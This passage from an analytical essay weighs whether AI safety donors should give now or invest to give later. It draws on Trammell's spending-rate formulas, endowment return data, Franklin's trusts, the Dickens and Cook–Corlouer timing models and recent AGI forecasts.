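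However, MacAskill assumes that the new option is worth 2 units whenever it appears. If its value also fell by 20% each year, waiting would never be better than giving at once, and a donor who waited indefinitely would expect only 0.57 units. So this strategy works well if new technology or a new organisation could create a valuable opportunity at any time, but badly if the whole field is running out of opportunities.

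Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) combined learning with the other factors. It multiplied investment returns over ten years by the chance that the money would still serve its purpose and by the change in how much good each dollar does. For donors who care mainly about the long-term future, it estimated that waiting would do nine times as much good as giving now on average, with a 70% chance of doing more good. For donors who want to help people alive today, waiting would do 2.1 times as much good on average, with only a 50% chance of doing more. Founders Pledge attributed the difference to how much evaluators already know about helping the poor.

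The average of nine depends mostly on expected gains in knowledge. Many of the experts whom Founders Pledge surveyed saw a meaningful chance that new knowledge would make grants more than ten times as cost-effective. These were opinions, and the experts did not all agree. The likely range around the average was also very wide, from 0.1 to nearly 40.

Averaging the ratio of good done later to good done now can also mislead. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, a dollar does 1 unit of good if given now and 10 if given later. In the other, it does 10 if given now and 1 if given later. The ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average about 5, yet giving now and waiting both do 5.5 units of good on average. The Founders Pledge model sets the good done by giving now to 1 in every future, so it can exaggerate the case for waiting. The 70% figure doesn't have this problem, and it is a much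 weaker reason to wait.

### Giving with borrowed money

MacAskill raises a puzzle for people who are sure that donors should give now. If a dollar does much more good today than next year, donors should give away their savings and then borrow to give more, repaying the loan with the money they would have donated later. Most people find this fanatical. But they think it sensible for governments to borrow for social programmes and for universities to hold on to their endowments, so MacAskill suspects that people are simply comfortable with whatever is normal.

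A commenter had already put the same puzzle to Karnofsky, who answered in January 2012 that giving a little every year teaches a donor how to give better, which one huge donation would not. Another reader pointed out that interest rates are higher on loans than on savings. Suppose a donor can earn 5% on savings without risk and borrow at 8%. If the cost of doing good rises by 6% a year, the donor should give away everything set aside for charity now, but not borrow to give more. Borrowing makes sense only if that cost rises by more than 8% a year.

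That gap explains why a donor with moderate views would give now but not borrow. In *Donating while in temporary debt (i.e. as a student)*, a student with loans at 7.9% asked whether to donate before paying them off. The student leaned towards recording what they felt they should be giving and donating that amount later. This is reasonable unless good opportunities are disappearing very fast.

People who think money is worth far more today than next year don't borrow to give, even though their views imply that they should. Someone who values $1 today as much as $1.40 next year should take any loan that costs less than 40% a year, including most credit cards. They may have good personal reasons not to, since they could lose their job and still owe the money. MacAskill notes that debt even has an advantage for donors who don't trust themselves to stay generous, because they will have to repay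 the loan whether or not they still care about the cause. A rich donor with a secure income has fewer such reasons to avoid debt. If they say money is worth far more today but would never borrow at 8%, they probably don't believe their own estimate.

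## Endowments and patient philanthropy

A donor with a small sum can pick one date and give it all away. A large fund has to decide what share to spend each year, because each further dollar it granted in the same year would do less good than the one before.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from economists' standard model. The fund earns a constant real return *r* and discounts later benefits at a constant yearly rate *δ*, either out of impatience or because the benefits may never come. The model also uses *η* from the Ramsey equation, which here measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as the fund spends more in the same year. If *η* is 1, doubling a year's spending halves the good that the next dollar does.

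Under the best plan, the fund can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar held for a year grows by *r*, but its benefits count for *δ* less. The fund should therefore spend more each year, at a pace where diminishing returns just cancel the gain from holding on to the dollar. That pace is (*r* − *δ*)/*η* a year. The fund itself has to grow at the same pace to keep this up forever, and it can spend the rest of its return. The share it should spend each year is

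*r* − (*r* − *δ*)/*η*.

The table shows the result for a fund of $100 million that earns 5% and discounts at 1%.

| *η* | Share spent each year | First year's spending | Yearly growth in spending | Spending after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1.0 million | 4% | $7.1 million |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | $2.3 million | 2.7% | $8.7 million |
| 2 | 3% | $3.0 million | 2% | $8.1 million |
| 4 | 4% | $4.0 million | 1% | $6.6 million |

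When *η* is 1, the share equals *δ*, whatever the investments earn. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also makes the fund richer, and the two effects cancel. When *η* is above 1, the second effect is stronger, so a fund that earns more should spend a larger share.

If *η* is 0.8 or less in this example, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the Keeler–Cretin paradox recurs. No best plan exists because returns diminish so slowly that the fund could always do more good by spending a smaller share, yet it would do the least good by never spending anything.

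The answer also depends heavily on the discount rate, *δ*. If *δ* is 5%, the same fund should spend 5% a year whatever *η* is. A donor who expects advanced AI within a few years would use a much higher *δ*.

Nobody has measured *η* for AI safety. Even for cash gifts to the very poor, where economists have studied it, whether waiting is better can depend on the value chosen. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a short online essay, compares the 5.2% real return on world shares over the past 125 years with the growth in the incomes of the world's poorest tenth, 2.62% a year over the past 35. With *η* at 1, a dollar's value to the poor falls by about 2.6% a year, so waiting is clearly better. But GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59. The value then falls by about 4.2% a year, and a 1% yearly chance of losing the money is enough to cancel the gain from waiting.

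### When other donors are less patient

The formula assumes that the fund is the only donor, but most causes have several, and some are more patient than others. Trammell cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism community. Of the 377 people who answered the relevant question, 44% did not discount benefits for being in the future, while 10% discounted them by at least 5% a year.

His model has two donors, one patient and one impatient, who fund the same public good. Both care about their combined spending and agree on how quickly its returns diminish. Each has a fixed sum set aside for charity, earns the same safe return on investments and can see what the other spends. They differ only in their discount rates.

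In the simplest outcome, the impatient donor pays for everything until their money runs out, and the patient donor pays for everything after that. The patient donor thinks the early years are already getting too much money, so they save for the years when nobody else will be paying. The impatient donor can foresee this, and spends even faster than they would alone.

When *η* is 1, the patient donor starts spending after

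*t* = ln[1 + (*B*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ / *B*ₚ*δ*ₚ) × exp(*δ*ₚ/*δ*ᵢ − 1)] / *δ*ᵢ

years, where *B* is a donor's budget and the subscripts stand for impatient and patient. Suppose each has $100 million, investments earn 5%, and the discount rates are 5% and 1%. The impatient donor spends about $7.2 million a year and runs out after 24 years. By then the patient donor's fund has more than tripled. It starts by spending about $3.2 million a year, which then grows by 4% a year. If the patient donor had only $10 million, they would wait 63 years.

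Total spending falls by more than half when the patient donor takes over, which neither donor wants. Trammell shows that both could do better by cooperating, with each threatening to act alone again if the other breaks the deal. The patient donor may also delay spending when the impatient donor ignores them completely. In that case, the patient donor would wait 28 years if the two had equal budgets, and would start immediately only if they held more than 80% of the money.

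Trammell argues that patience can favour delay even when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. The benefits of survival last forever, but the donor is still choosing between protection now and more protection later, after the money has grown. He finds that the same split between early and late spending can arise in a simpler version of the model that covers spending to prevent human extinction. But if a dollar lowers the risk so much more today that investment returns can't make up the difference, both donors prefer to spend it today. For AI safety, the case for waiting therefore depends on how the danger and the chances to reduce it are spread over time.

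Unlike Trammell's impatient donor, Good Ventures is in a hurry because its advisers think transformative AI may be close, not because they care less about later benefits. A patient donor who agrees with them about AI should hurry too. Trammell's model also treats the two donors' dollars as interchangeable, whereas Coefficient Giving argues that outside donors' money can do more good than Good Ventures' next dollar. Finally, neither donor in the model learns anything, and their investments pay a steady return forever.

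### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Trammell's research led Founders Pledge to set up a fund for donors who want to give later. It launched in 2021 with $1 million from backers including Jaan Tallinn. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes it as a rainy day fund for humanity. The fund invests pooled donations in a low-cost global share index fund until an extraordinary need or opportunity to protect humanity's future arises, which could take centuries. A committee that includes Trammell decides when this has happened.

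Until then, the committee makes grants totaling less than 1% of the fund each year, mainly to keep in practice. Founders Pledge pays the running costs and plans to turn the fund into an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it holds at least $10 million by then.

The fund now holds $3,249,320, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. It granted $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025, a total of about 0.3% of its present value. At 7% a year and with no new donations, it would take about 17 years to reach $10 million and 51 years to reach $100 million. Becoming independent on schedule therefore depends on attracting donors rather than on compounding.

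The 2025 grant went to METR, which could help investigate the Hugging Face breach ten months later only because other donors had already paid for its team. A fund that holds its money for emergencies relies on others to train the people it will want to hire, and $5,393 a year is too little to train anyone. This is a weakness of an emergency fund as a complete plan for AI safety, but it matters much less if plenty of other donors are paying for the training.

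### What endowments have earned

Anyone who plans to give later needs their investments to do well, and American colleges have long experience of investing endowments. The 657 institutions in the latest NACUBO-Commonfund survey held $944 billion in endowments in June 2025. Their returns had averaged 7.7% a year over ten years and 6.6% over twenty-five, before inflation. They spent 4.9% of their endowments in the latest year.

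Those returns barely cover spending and inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year over the twenty-five years, so a college that earned 6.6% and always spent 4.9% would have lost almost 1% of its purchasing power a year. The last ten years were better. Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 College and University Investment Pool Returns* puts the median real return after spending at 0.8%, so a gift from ten years ago could buy slightly more now than when the donor made it.

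Many endowments would have done better in index funds. Cambridge Associates' *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Review of Endowments* compares them with a mix of 70% world shares and 30% US bonds. In the year to June 2025, the mix returned 13.4% and the median endowment returned 11.7%. Over three years, the median endowment trailed the mix by 3 percentage points a year, and only 8% of endowments beat it.

Smaller charities have a worse record. Lo, Matveyev and Zeume studied more than 374,000 American nonprofits from 2008 to 2020, according to TEBI's *Poor endowment investment performance costing America's charities billions* (2025). The average endowment earned 4.3% a year after costs, while a plain mix of shares, bonds, property and cash earned 6.7%. Over thirteen years, $10 million would have grown to $17.3 million at 4.3% and $23.2 million at 6.7%. Endowments under $1 million did worst, partly because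 they kept a fifth of their money in cash.

Richard Ennis, a former investment consultant, found that large endowments beat a comparable index by 4.1 percentage points a year for about fifteen years before the 2008 financial crisis, according to TEBI, an investment website that favours index funds. They did it with "alternative" investments such as private companies and hedge funds. Over the sixteen years to June 2024, they trailed his index by 2.4 points a year, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). Ennis blames the high cost of those alternatives.

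Cambridge Associates is less pessimistic about private investments. Endowments with more than 40% of their money in private investments had a median return of 9.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 7.6% for all endowments. Some of the difference may be due to skill in picking managers, and the company warns that past success may not continue.

A donor can avoid most of these problems by buying a low-cost index fund, as the Patient Philanthropy Fund does. The poor record of endowments is therefore a reason to invest simply, but only a weak reason to give sooner. The record matters more to donors who leave the investing to a committee. If the committee falls 2.4 percentage points short of a 7% annual return, $10 million grows to $15.7 million in ten years instead of $19.7 million.

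### Payout rules and closing dates

The 5% payout rule prevents patient American private foundations from keeping all their money invested to give later. A foundation that starts with $100 million, pays out exactly 5% a year and earns a real return of 7% will have about $270 million in today's money after fifty years. With a 5% return it will still have $100 million, and with a 3% return about $36 million. Colleges don't have to follow the rule, but they choose to spend almost the same share of their endowments.

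Trammell suggests that one possible reason for the 5% figure is to stop foundations from gaining ever more influence. If capital earns 7% a year after inflation and the economy grows by 2%, a fund that spends 5% grows no faster than the economy.

The rule can greatly harm a patient donor's goals. The earlier fund, with a 5% return, a 1% discount rate and *η* at 1, would ideally spend 1% a year. By Trammell's formula, forcing it to spend 5% is as bad, by the donor's own values, as taking away 91% of its money. With *η* at 2, the equivalent loss is 44%. It can approach 100% when other donors are impatient and the patient donor provides only a tiny share of the total, because the rule makes the donor spend in years when the cause already has plenty of money.

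These figures depend on payouts in the distant future. The fund that must spend 5% pays out $5 million every year, while the unrestricted one starts at $1 million and takes about forty years to catch up. A donor who only cares about that period loses nothing from the rule.

Some large foundations spend much more than the rule requires. The Gates Foundation's yearly budget is about 12% of the endowment it held when it set its 2045 closing date, though Gates will also add more money. At a real return of 5%, closing in twenty years lets a fund spend 8% of its starting value each year, instead of the 5% a permanent fund can spend. In exchange, the foundation gives up all spending after 2045. This is worthwhile if its best opportunities come early, and it also leaves future trustees with no money to redirect.

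### Benjamin Franklin's two trusts

The best-known test of very patient giving began in 1790, when Benjamin Franklin died and left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Schwartz, in *Ben Franklin’s Gift That Keeps On Giving*, puts each gift at roughly $100,000 in 2008 dollars. Franklin wanted the cities to lend the money at 5% interest to young married tradesmen starting out. The cities could spend part of the fund after a hundred years and the rest after two hundred.

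Franklin's trusts left Boston with more than $4.6 million and Philadelphia with $2.3 million in 1990, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $6.5 million for 1991 and says Franklin had forecast $36 million. Based on Schwartz's estimate of the original gifts, both trusts grew by roughly 2% a year after inflation, not counting the money the cities took out after the first century.

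The Monitor blames defaults, incompetence, lost records, a lack of interest and graft. Courts had to step in to stop abuses. Still, both funds survived two centuries and paid for useful things. Boston gave its final share to a technical college the trust had helped found, and Philadelphia spent its share on job training for school leavers. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin’s Donor Story* adds that the institute, a science museum in Philadelphia, received $850,000.

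The trusts also drifted from their original purpose. Franklin had chosen tradesmen as the borrowers, but Boston lent money to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990, according to Mental Floss. He might have objected, though lending to young people at the start of a career is close to what he wanted. Few people in 1960 started out as he had imagined, so much of the money might have sat idle if the trustees had followed his terms exactly.

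A founder of an AI safety fund would face the same choice. A narrow purpose, such as research on a particular way of controlling language models, could be useless in twenty years. A broad purpose, such as "making AI go well", would let later trustees fund almost anything, including an AI company. Having several independent trustees makes it harder for one person to redirect the money, and a closing date leaves less time for the purpose to become outdated.

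Franklin's trusts are also a biased sample. People still write about them because they lasted, and nobody knows how many similar gifts disappeared early. The two trusts show that a fund can last two hundred years, but they are little help in estimating how likely that is.

### Law, power and the recipients' own choice

Governments can change the tax and payout rules before a fund gives its money away. In 2025 the United States raised the tax on the richest college endowments to 8% of their investment income. Yale expects to pay about $300 million a year, according to Higher Ed Dive. A tax of 8% on every year's gains would reduce a 7% return to 6.4%, and after a hundred years the fund would be about 40% smaller than it would have been without the tax. In 2021 two senators proposed payout requirements for donor-advised funds, which currently let patient donors avoid the 5% rule.

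Opposition tends to grow with the size of the fund. In 1961 the US government fought trusts that planned to compound for 500 years, and Trammell quotes fears from the time that the trusts would "shatter the nation's financial structure". The fears had some basis, because a fund that grows by 4% a year in an economy that grows by 2% will have about seven times its original share of the economy after a century.

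Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, considers this decisive. Bouchard guesses that governments would almost certainly outlaw funds that grew as rich as simple extrapolation suggests, and that any fund that escaped a ban would eventually threaten democracy. Bouchard also repeats the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that patient philanthropy is already illegal in most Western democracies. That claim is at least too simple for the United States, where a private foundation can invest for centuries as long as it pays out 5% a year.

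A fund worth trillions of dollars poses a real danger to democracy, but the danger from a $3 million fund is negligible. This danger is a reason to limit how much money a fund may hold and for how long, rather than to give everything away this year. A donor who plans to wait ten or twenty years has little to fear from a ban or from unlimited growth, though a tax or a new payout rule could still take effect in that time.

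Bouchard's first main argument is that recipients can do the investing themselves. If a donor puts $10 billion meant for the world's poorest people into an index fund that returns 7% a year, it becomes $8.68 trillion after a hundred years. If the donor gives them the $10 billion now, they can buy the same fund and leave their descendants the same amount, or spend some of it earlier if they need food or medicine more. If they would rather spend it all now, Bouchard takes this as evidence that spending it now is better for them.

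Trammell's work suggests the reply that recipients may save less than would be best for their descendants, because they may die before the investment pays off and they face temptations to spend that a distant donor does not. This reply works only if the donor is entitled to put the descendants' interests ahead of the recipients' own wishes. Putting the descendants first is hard to defend when a family would spend the money on food or medicine, but easier if the recipients are comfortable and the benefits of waiting are very large.

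Bouchard's second argument compares lives saved. Today $10 billion could save about 1.8 million lives at $5,500 each. In a hundred years the poorest countries might be as rich as the United States is now, and saving a life there might cost $7.5 million. The $8.68 trillion would then save about 1.2 million people, a third fewer. Bouchard admits that the result is highly sensitive to its assumptions. The $7.5 million figure implies that the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5% a year. If it rose by 6.5% a year instead, the invested money would save 2.9 million people, more than giving now would.

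Neither argument applies directly to AI safety. A donor can give cash to a poor family and let them decide when to spend it, but safer AI would benefit almost everyone, and no donor can give all those people the money and leave the timing to them. The nearest equivalent is to give the money to an organisation that works on AI safety and let it decide when to spend.

### Endowing an AI safety institute

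The main purpose of an endowment for a research institute is independence, so a donor can fund one without believing that later spending will do more good. A group that lives on yearly grants has to keep its funders happy, and can close quickly if it doesn't, as the Center for AI Policy did. An institute that investigates AI companies has another reason to want its own money, because many of the field's new donors will own shares in those companies.

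An endowment can help an institution when other income falls. In the 2025 fiscal year, when the federal government withdrew grants and new gifts to endowments fell by 9%, American colleges drew $33.4 billion from their endowments, 11% more than the year before, according to Institutional Investor. However, most colleges also collect tuition fees, and an AI safety institute usually has no similar source of income.

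Endowing an institute so that it can be independent is expensive. The table shows how much a donor would have to set aside today to give it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation, if the money earns a real return of 5%.

| Length of support | Cost today |
|---|---|
| Five years | $43 million |
| Ten years | $77 million |
| Forever | $200 million |

Endowing a real institute can cost much more. Providing Redwood Research with $35 million a year, roughly the rate of its latest recommended grant, would take an endowment of $700 million, about twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025.

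A permanent endowment also keeps paying even if the institute stops being useful. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that this happens, because the staff get worse or the research goes out of date. On average, half the value of the $200 million would then go to years after the institute had stopped being useful. A donor who gives five years of funding at a time can stop at the next renewal and support somebody else. But this power to stop also makes the institute dependent on the donor, so the donor must give up some of it to make the institute more independent.

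The timing of the spending matters even more. If the next five years are the most important period for AI safety, the permanently endowed institute will spend about $50 million in that time and still hold around $200 million at the end. With the same money, the donor could have paid for four similar institutes over those five years and had almost $30 million left.

A ten-year fund that the institute controls is often a better compromise. With a $77 million fund, staff could publish findings that embarrass a donor or an AI company without risking next year's salaries, and they could spend faster in an emergency. The institute should keep the money in assets other than AI shares, so that a report that hurts an AI company doesn't also shrink the institute's budget. A permanent endowment makes more sense for work that society will need for many decades and that donors might be tempted to punish,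 such as investigating accidents at AI companies.

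## How the expected arrival of advanced AI changes the spending rate

AI safety grants may stop being useful once advanced AI arrives. If its arrival goes badly, nobody may be left to spend the money, or people may no longer control what happens. If it goes well, the danger will have passed.

Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. A grant planned for one year from now then has a 90% chance of being made before AI arrives, and a grant planned for ten years from now has a 35% chance. Reducing the value of benefits by 10% for each year of delay gives the same numbers, so the chance of AI arriving acts like a discount rate, even for a patient donor.

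At a 7% return, $10 million nearly doubles in ten years. But if there is only a 35% chance that advanced AI will arrive later than that, the larger sum is worth about as much as $6.9 million granted now, assuming a dollar does equal good in both years. The investment would have to return 11% a year to break even.

For a large fund, the yearly chance adds to *δ* in the spending-rate formula. The table uses the earlier example of a fund that earns 5% and discounts at 1% for other reasons.

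| Yearly chance that the deadline arrives | Median wait | Share to spend each year if *η* is 1 | Share to spend each year if *η* is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 34 years | 3% | 4% |
| 5% | 14 years | 6% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 7 years | 11% | 8% |
| 20% | 3 years | 21% | 13% |

With a 10% yearly chance that advanced AI arrives and *η* at 1, a $100 million fund should spend $11 million in its first year instead of $1 million. Its spending then shrinks by 6% a year instead of growing by 4%. A higher *η* now lowers the starting rate, because concentrating spending in the early years wastes more of the money.

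This calculation assumes that the yearly chance of advanced AI arriving never changes and that each grant produces its benefit in the year the donor makes it. But in AI safety, that chance rises and falls over time, and research accumulates, so the benefit depends on how much people know when advanced AI arrives.

### Waiting until AI is near

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* (Dickens, 2021) modelled all AI safety donors as one fund. Once a decade, the fund decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. In the model, making advanced AI safe takes an unknown amount of research, and everyone dies if the fund hasn't paid for enough when AI arrives. Otherwise, humanity survives and the fund can spend its remaining money on other good things.

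The time until advanced AI arrives and the amount of research needed both follow log-normal distributions. AI is therefore as likely to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it, and very long waits remain possible. The value of the remaining money grows with the logarithm of its amount, so each doubling adds the same benefit.

As long as advanced AI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, the best plan is to spend nothing on research and let the money grow. Within a few decades of the median estimated arrival date, the fund should spend about 30% of its capital per decade, or about 3% a year. If that date passes and advanced AI still hasn't arrived, the fund should spend more slowly.

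Dickens ran the model with three median dates for the arrival of advanced AI. If the median is a hundred years away, the fund spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. If it is 2050, which surveys of AI researchers suggested at the time, spending peaks at 3% a year. If it is only ten years away, the fund spends 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% after that.

Even the 5% is low for a fund that has a 50% chance of facing extinction or safety within ten years. The rate is low mainly because the model assigns value to leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the optimal spending each decade was a much larger share of the fund, sometimes all of it. Dickens thought this made the question trivial, since a fund with no other use for its money will obviously spend heavily on safety. But a donor who has set money aside only for AI safety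 also has no other use for it, so the earlier draft fits them better.

The model also assumes that the fund can turn any amount of money into research instantly. In practice, a new research group needs years to hire and train people, and a fund that waits for the last decade may find no researchers to fund. When a reader asked how the results would apply to people rather than money, Dickens ran an example in which recruitment and training expanded the workforce by 20% a year. With a median date of 2050, the model allocated everyone to recruitment and training until then, and only afterwards moved about 30% of each decade's labour into research. A fund can therefore spend nothing on research and still make many grants to pay for training.

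### Money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, October 2022) presents a more detailed model. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. The model again assumes a single funder, but one that can buy both research and influence. Research means knowledge of how to make AI safe, and includes skilled researchers as well as their findings. Influence means some control over how companies develop AI, through laws or personal connections.

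Let *M* be the funder's money, *R* its stock of research and *I* its stock of influence. Each year it spends *x* on research and *y* on influence. With the model's default settings, the three stocks change at these rates:

- Money: *rM* − *x* − *y*
- Research: *x*⁰·³ − 0.03*R*
- Influence: *c* × *y*⁰·² × *I*⁰·³ − 0.25*I*

Money grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending. The small exponents on *x* and *y* reflect diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending buys only 23% more new research, and doubling spending on influence buys 15% more influence. Research goes out of date at 3% a year, while influence fades at 25% a year, so half of it is gone in less than three years. The *I*⁰·³ term makes influence easier to gain for those who already have some. The factor *c* falls as more groups compete for influence, from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when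 the same spending buys one-fiftieth as much influence as it did in 2015.

In the model, research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Another dollar therefore improves the odds most in the middle of the curve and very little near either end. The model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, and discounts later success by 2% a year because other disasters might come first. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest total.

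The table shows the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | AGI by 2030 (median) | AGI by 2040 (median) | AGI by 2050 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is close and the slowest if it is far away. A funder with decades can let its money grow until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with only eight years has to try to reach it right away.

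Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3% a year. For example, if a sixth of the $17.8 billion then committed to Open Philanthropy was for AI, the $80 million it spent on AI in 2021 was less than 3% of that share. They found that the best plan usually did 5 to 15% better than spending only the money's yearly growth, and 15 to 50% better than continuing at roughly the donors' actual rate.

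These gains are relative, so a 15% gain might raise the chance of success from 30% to 34.5%. The higher range also looks generous, because in the detailed results the best plan beats spending 4% a year by more than 15% in only three of the nine cases. The gain is 39% for a medium-difficulty problem with AGI by 2030 and less than 2% for a hard problem with AGI by 2050, although Cook and Corlouer describe these figures as lower bounds. In the same model, starting with 10% more money raised the result by about 5%, and starting with 50% more raised it by 22%. Choosing the best plan instead of spending only the growth was therefore worth about as much as having 10 to 35% more money.

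They also tested the effect of giving the funder a warning shortly before AGI arrived. A half-year warning, in which the funder could spend a tenth of its remaining money, improved the result by 36%. A one-year warning, in which it could spend a fifth, improved the result by 56%. In the model, the funder also spent faster before the warning, though one might expect the prospect of a warning to be a reason to save. Cook expected the opposite effect in a later version, so this result isn't reliable.

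The model has about 40 settings, and Cook admitted spending as little as five minutes on some. A month after publication, Cook ran it again with a range of values for nearly every setting. The best constant spending rate fell to between 4 and 6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These rates are much lower than 35%, but still above what donors were spending.

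One of the uncertain settings soon went out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed that the money was growing by 20% a year and that the funder started with $4 billion, a figure based on about $32 billion across all of effective altruism. More than half of that $32 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published.

### Dividing a budget over uncertain dates

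In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) uses only simple arithmetic to work out how fast to empty a donor-advised fund that might hold most of the money Dickens will ever give.

If Dickens knew when AI would make further donations useless, the plan would be to give the same amount every year until then, because early donations can have compounding effects, later ones benefit from better information, and Dickens isn't sure which matters more. Since nobody knows the date, Dickens splits the budget between possible dates according to how likely each one is.

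Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or ten, and a donor has $10 million. The donor sets aside $5 million for each possibility, spending the first half at $1 million a year for five years and the second at $500,000 a year for ten. Total spending is $1.5 million a year, or 15% of the original sum, for the first five years, and $500,000 a year, or 5%, for the next five. If AI arrives in five years, the donor will still have $2.5 million. If it doesn't, the donor spends that money evenly over the next five years, which is the right pace for someone who now knows AI is exactly five years away.

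With many possible dates, the share of the original sum to give in year *t* is

the sum of *P*(*T*) / *T* over every year *T* from *t* onwards,

where *P*(*T*) is the chance that the date is *T* years away. Dickens used a median of seven years and tried two distributions. One was log-normal. The other ruled out the first three years but gave more weight to very distant dates. Both suggested giving about 20% in the first year and less in each later year. Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, since every year without AI changes the odds.

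The rule is easy to use, but it doesn't find the plan that does the most good on average. In the two-date example, if *η* is 1 and the money earns nothing, the best plan gives 13.3% a year at first and 6.7% later, a slightly more even split than Dickens's 15% and 5%. The gap is much larger when AI could arrive within a year. With a constant 10% yearly chance, Dickens's rule gives 26% in the first year, because it allots a tenth of the money to the possibility that this year is the last and adds a share for every later date. The best plan, on the same assumptions about *η* and returns, gives 10%. So the 20% is a reasonable rule of thumb for someone with a seven-year median, though it is somewhat too fast.

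### How far forecasts have moved

The two older models were built when AGI was expected much later than it is now. In 2021, Dickens used 2050 as a typical median forecast. The forecasting site Metaculus, which Cook and Corlouer consulted, had a median of 2040 in October 2022. Donors are also spending faster than they were then. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety in 2026 should be at least twelve times what it spent on AI in 2021, so the finding that donors spend at most 3% is also out of date.

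Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have moved both later and earlier. In early 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which AI surpasses people at a wide range of tasks in 2027. By February 2026 the group thought progress was running at two-thirds of the expected pace and had moved its forecast to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August the group's forecasts had moved only slightly earlier.

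In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI will be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Three months earlier, the most optimistic of them about AI progress gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace even a company's researchers before 2029.

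Others expect advanced AI to take longer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. In July 2026 Toby Ord told Wiblin that his median date for AI able to take over the world was 2038. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 from its expert panel. However, the panel was asked when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it first appears.

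Forecasters who expect slower AI progress have a worse recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who are usually the best at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. This is a reason to lean towards earlier dates for advanced AI, but predicting AI's abilities over 18 months is easier than predicting when it will transform the world.

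These differences change how much a fund should spend. A median of 2050 corresponds to a yearly chance of arrival of about 3%, and a median of 2038 to about 6%. With *η* at 1 and a 1% discount for other reasons, a fund should spend 4% a year in the first case and 7% in the second. If there is a 50% chance that the deadline arrives within the next year, it should spend about half its money in that year. Few donors could spend that much well, and the older models did not cover a date so close.

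### What the models leave out

All three models treat the arrival of AI as a single moment after which safety grants do nothing. A more gradual change would weaken the case for spending quickly. If a safety grant kept half its value after AI arrived, a 10% yearly chance of arrival would add only about 5 percentage points to *δ* at first. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent AI would lack experience and might need six months to twenty years to do senior jobs well. Human researchers and officials could still matter during that time. If grants were worth more after AI arrived than before, its expected arrival would become a reason to save, as MacAskill's proposal for the intelligence explosion assumes.

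Grants may stop being useful well before advanced AI arrives. If a new research group takes two years to produce anything and AI arrives in seven, a donor who funds it in year six has wasted the money. The models also treat AI's arrival date as fixed. If policy work could delay AI, donors would have another reason to fund that work early, while it can still take effect.

Assumed investment returns matter less than one might expect. Dickens leaves them out of the 2026 model because a 5% return would hardly change the results, though one reader objected that AI-focused funds have earned far more. Returns still make no difference to the best spending rate when *η* is 1. With a 10% yearly chance of advanced AI arriving, raising the return from 5% to 20% lifts the best rate from 8% to 15.5% if *η* is 2. If *η* is 0.8, the same rise cuts it from 12.5% to about 9%.

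A small donor should be careful with any of these percentages, because the older models calculate a spending rate for all donors combined. Suppose the field ought to spend $2 billion this year and will actually spend $1.8 billion. A donor with $10 million can't close that gap, so giving all of it now is more useful than giving 10%. If the field is about to spend too much, the same donor should give nothing yet. Dickens's 2026 model covers a single donor but leaves out what other donors spend. One reader replied that the expected growth in other people's donations significantly influenced their own donations.

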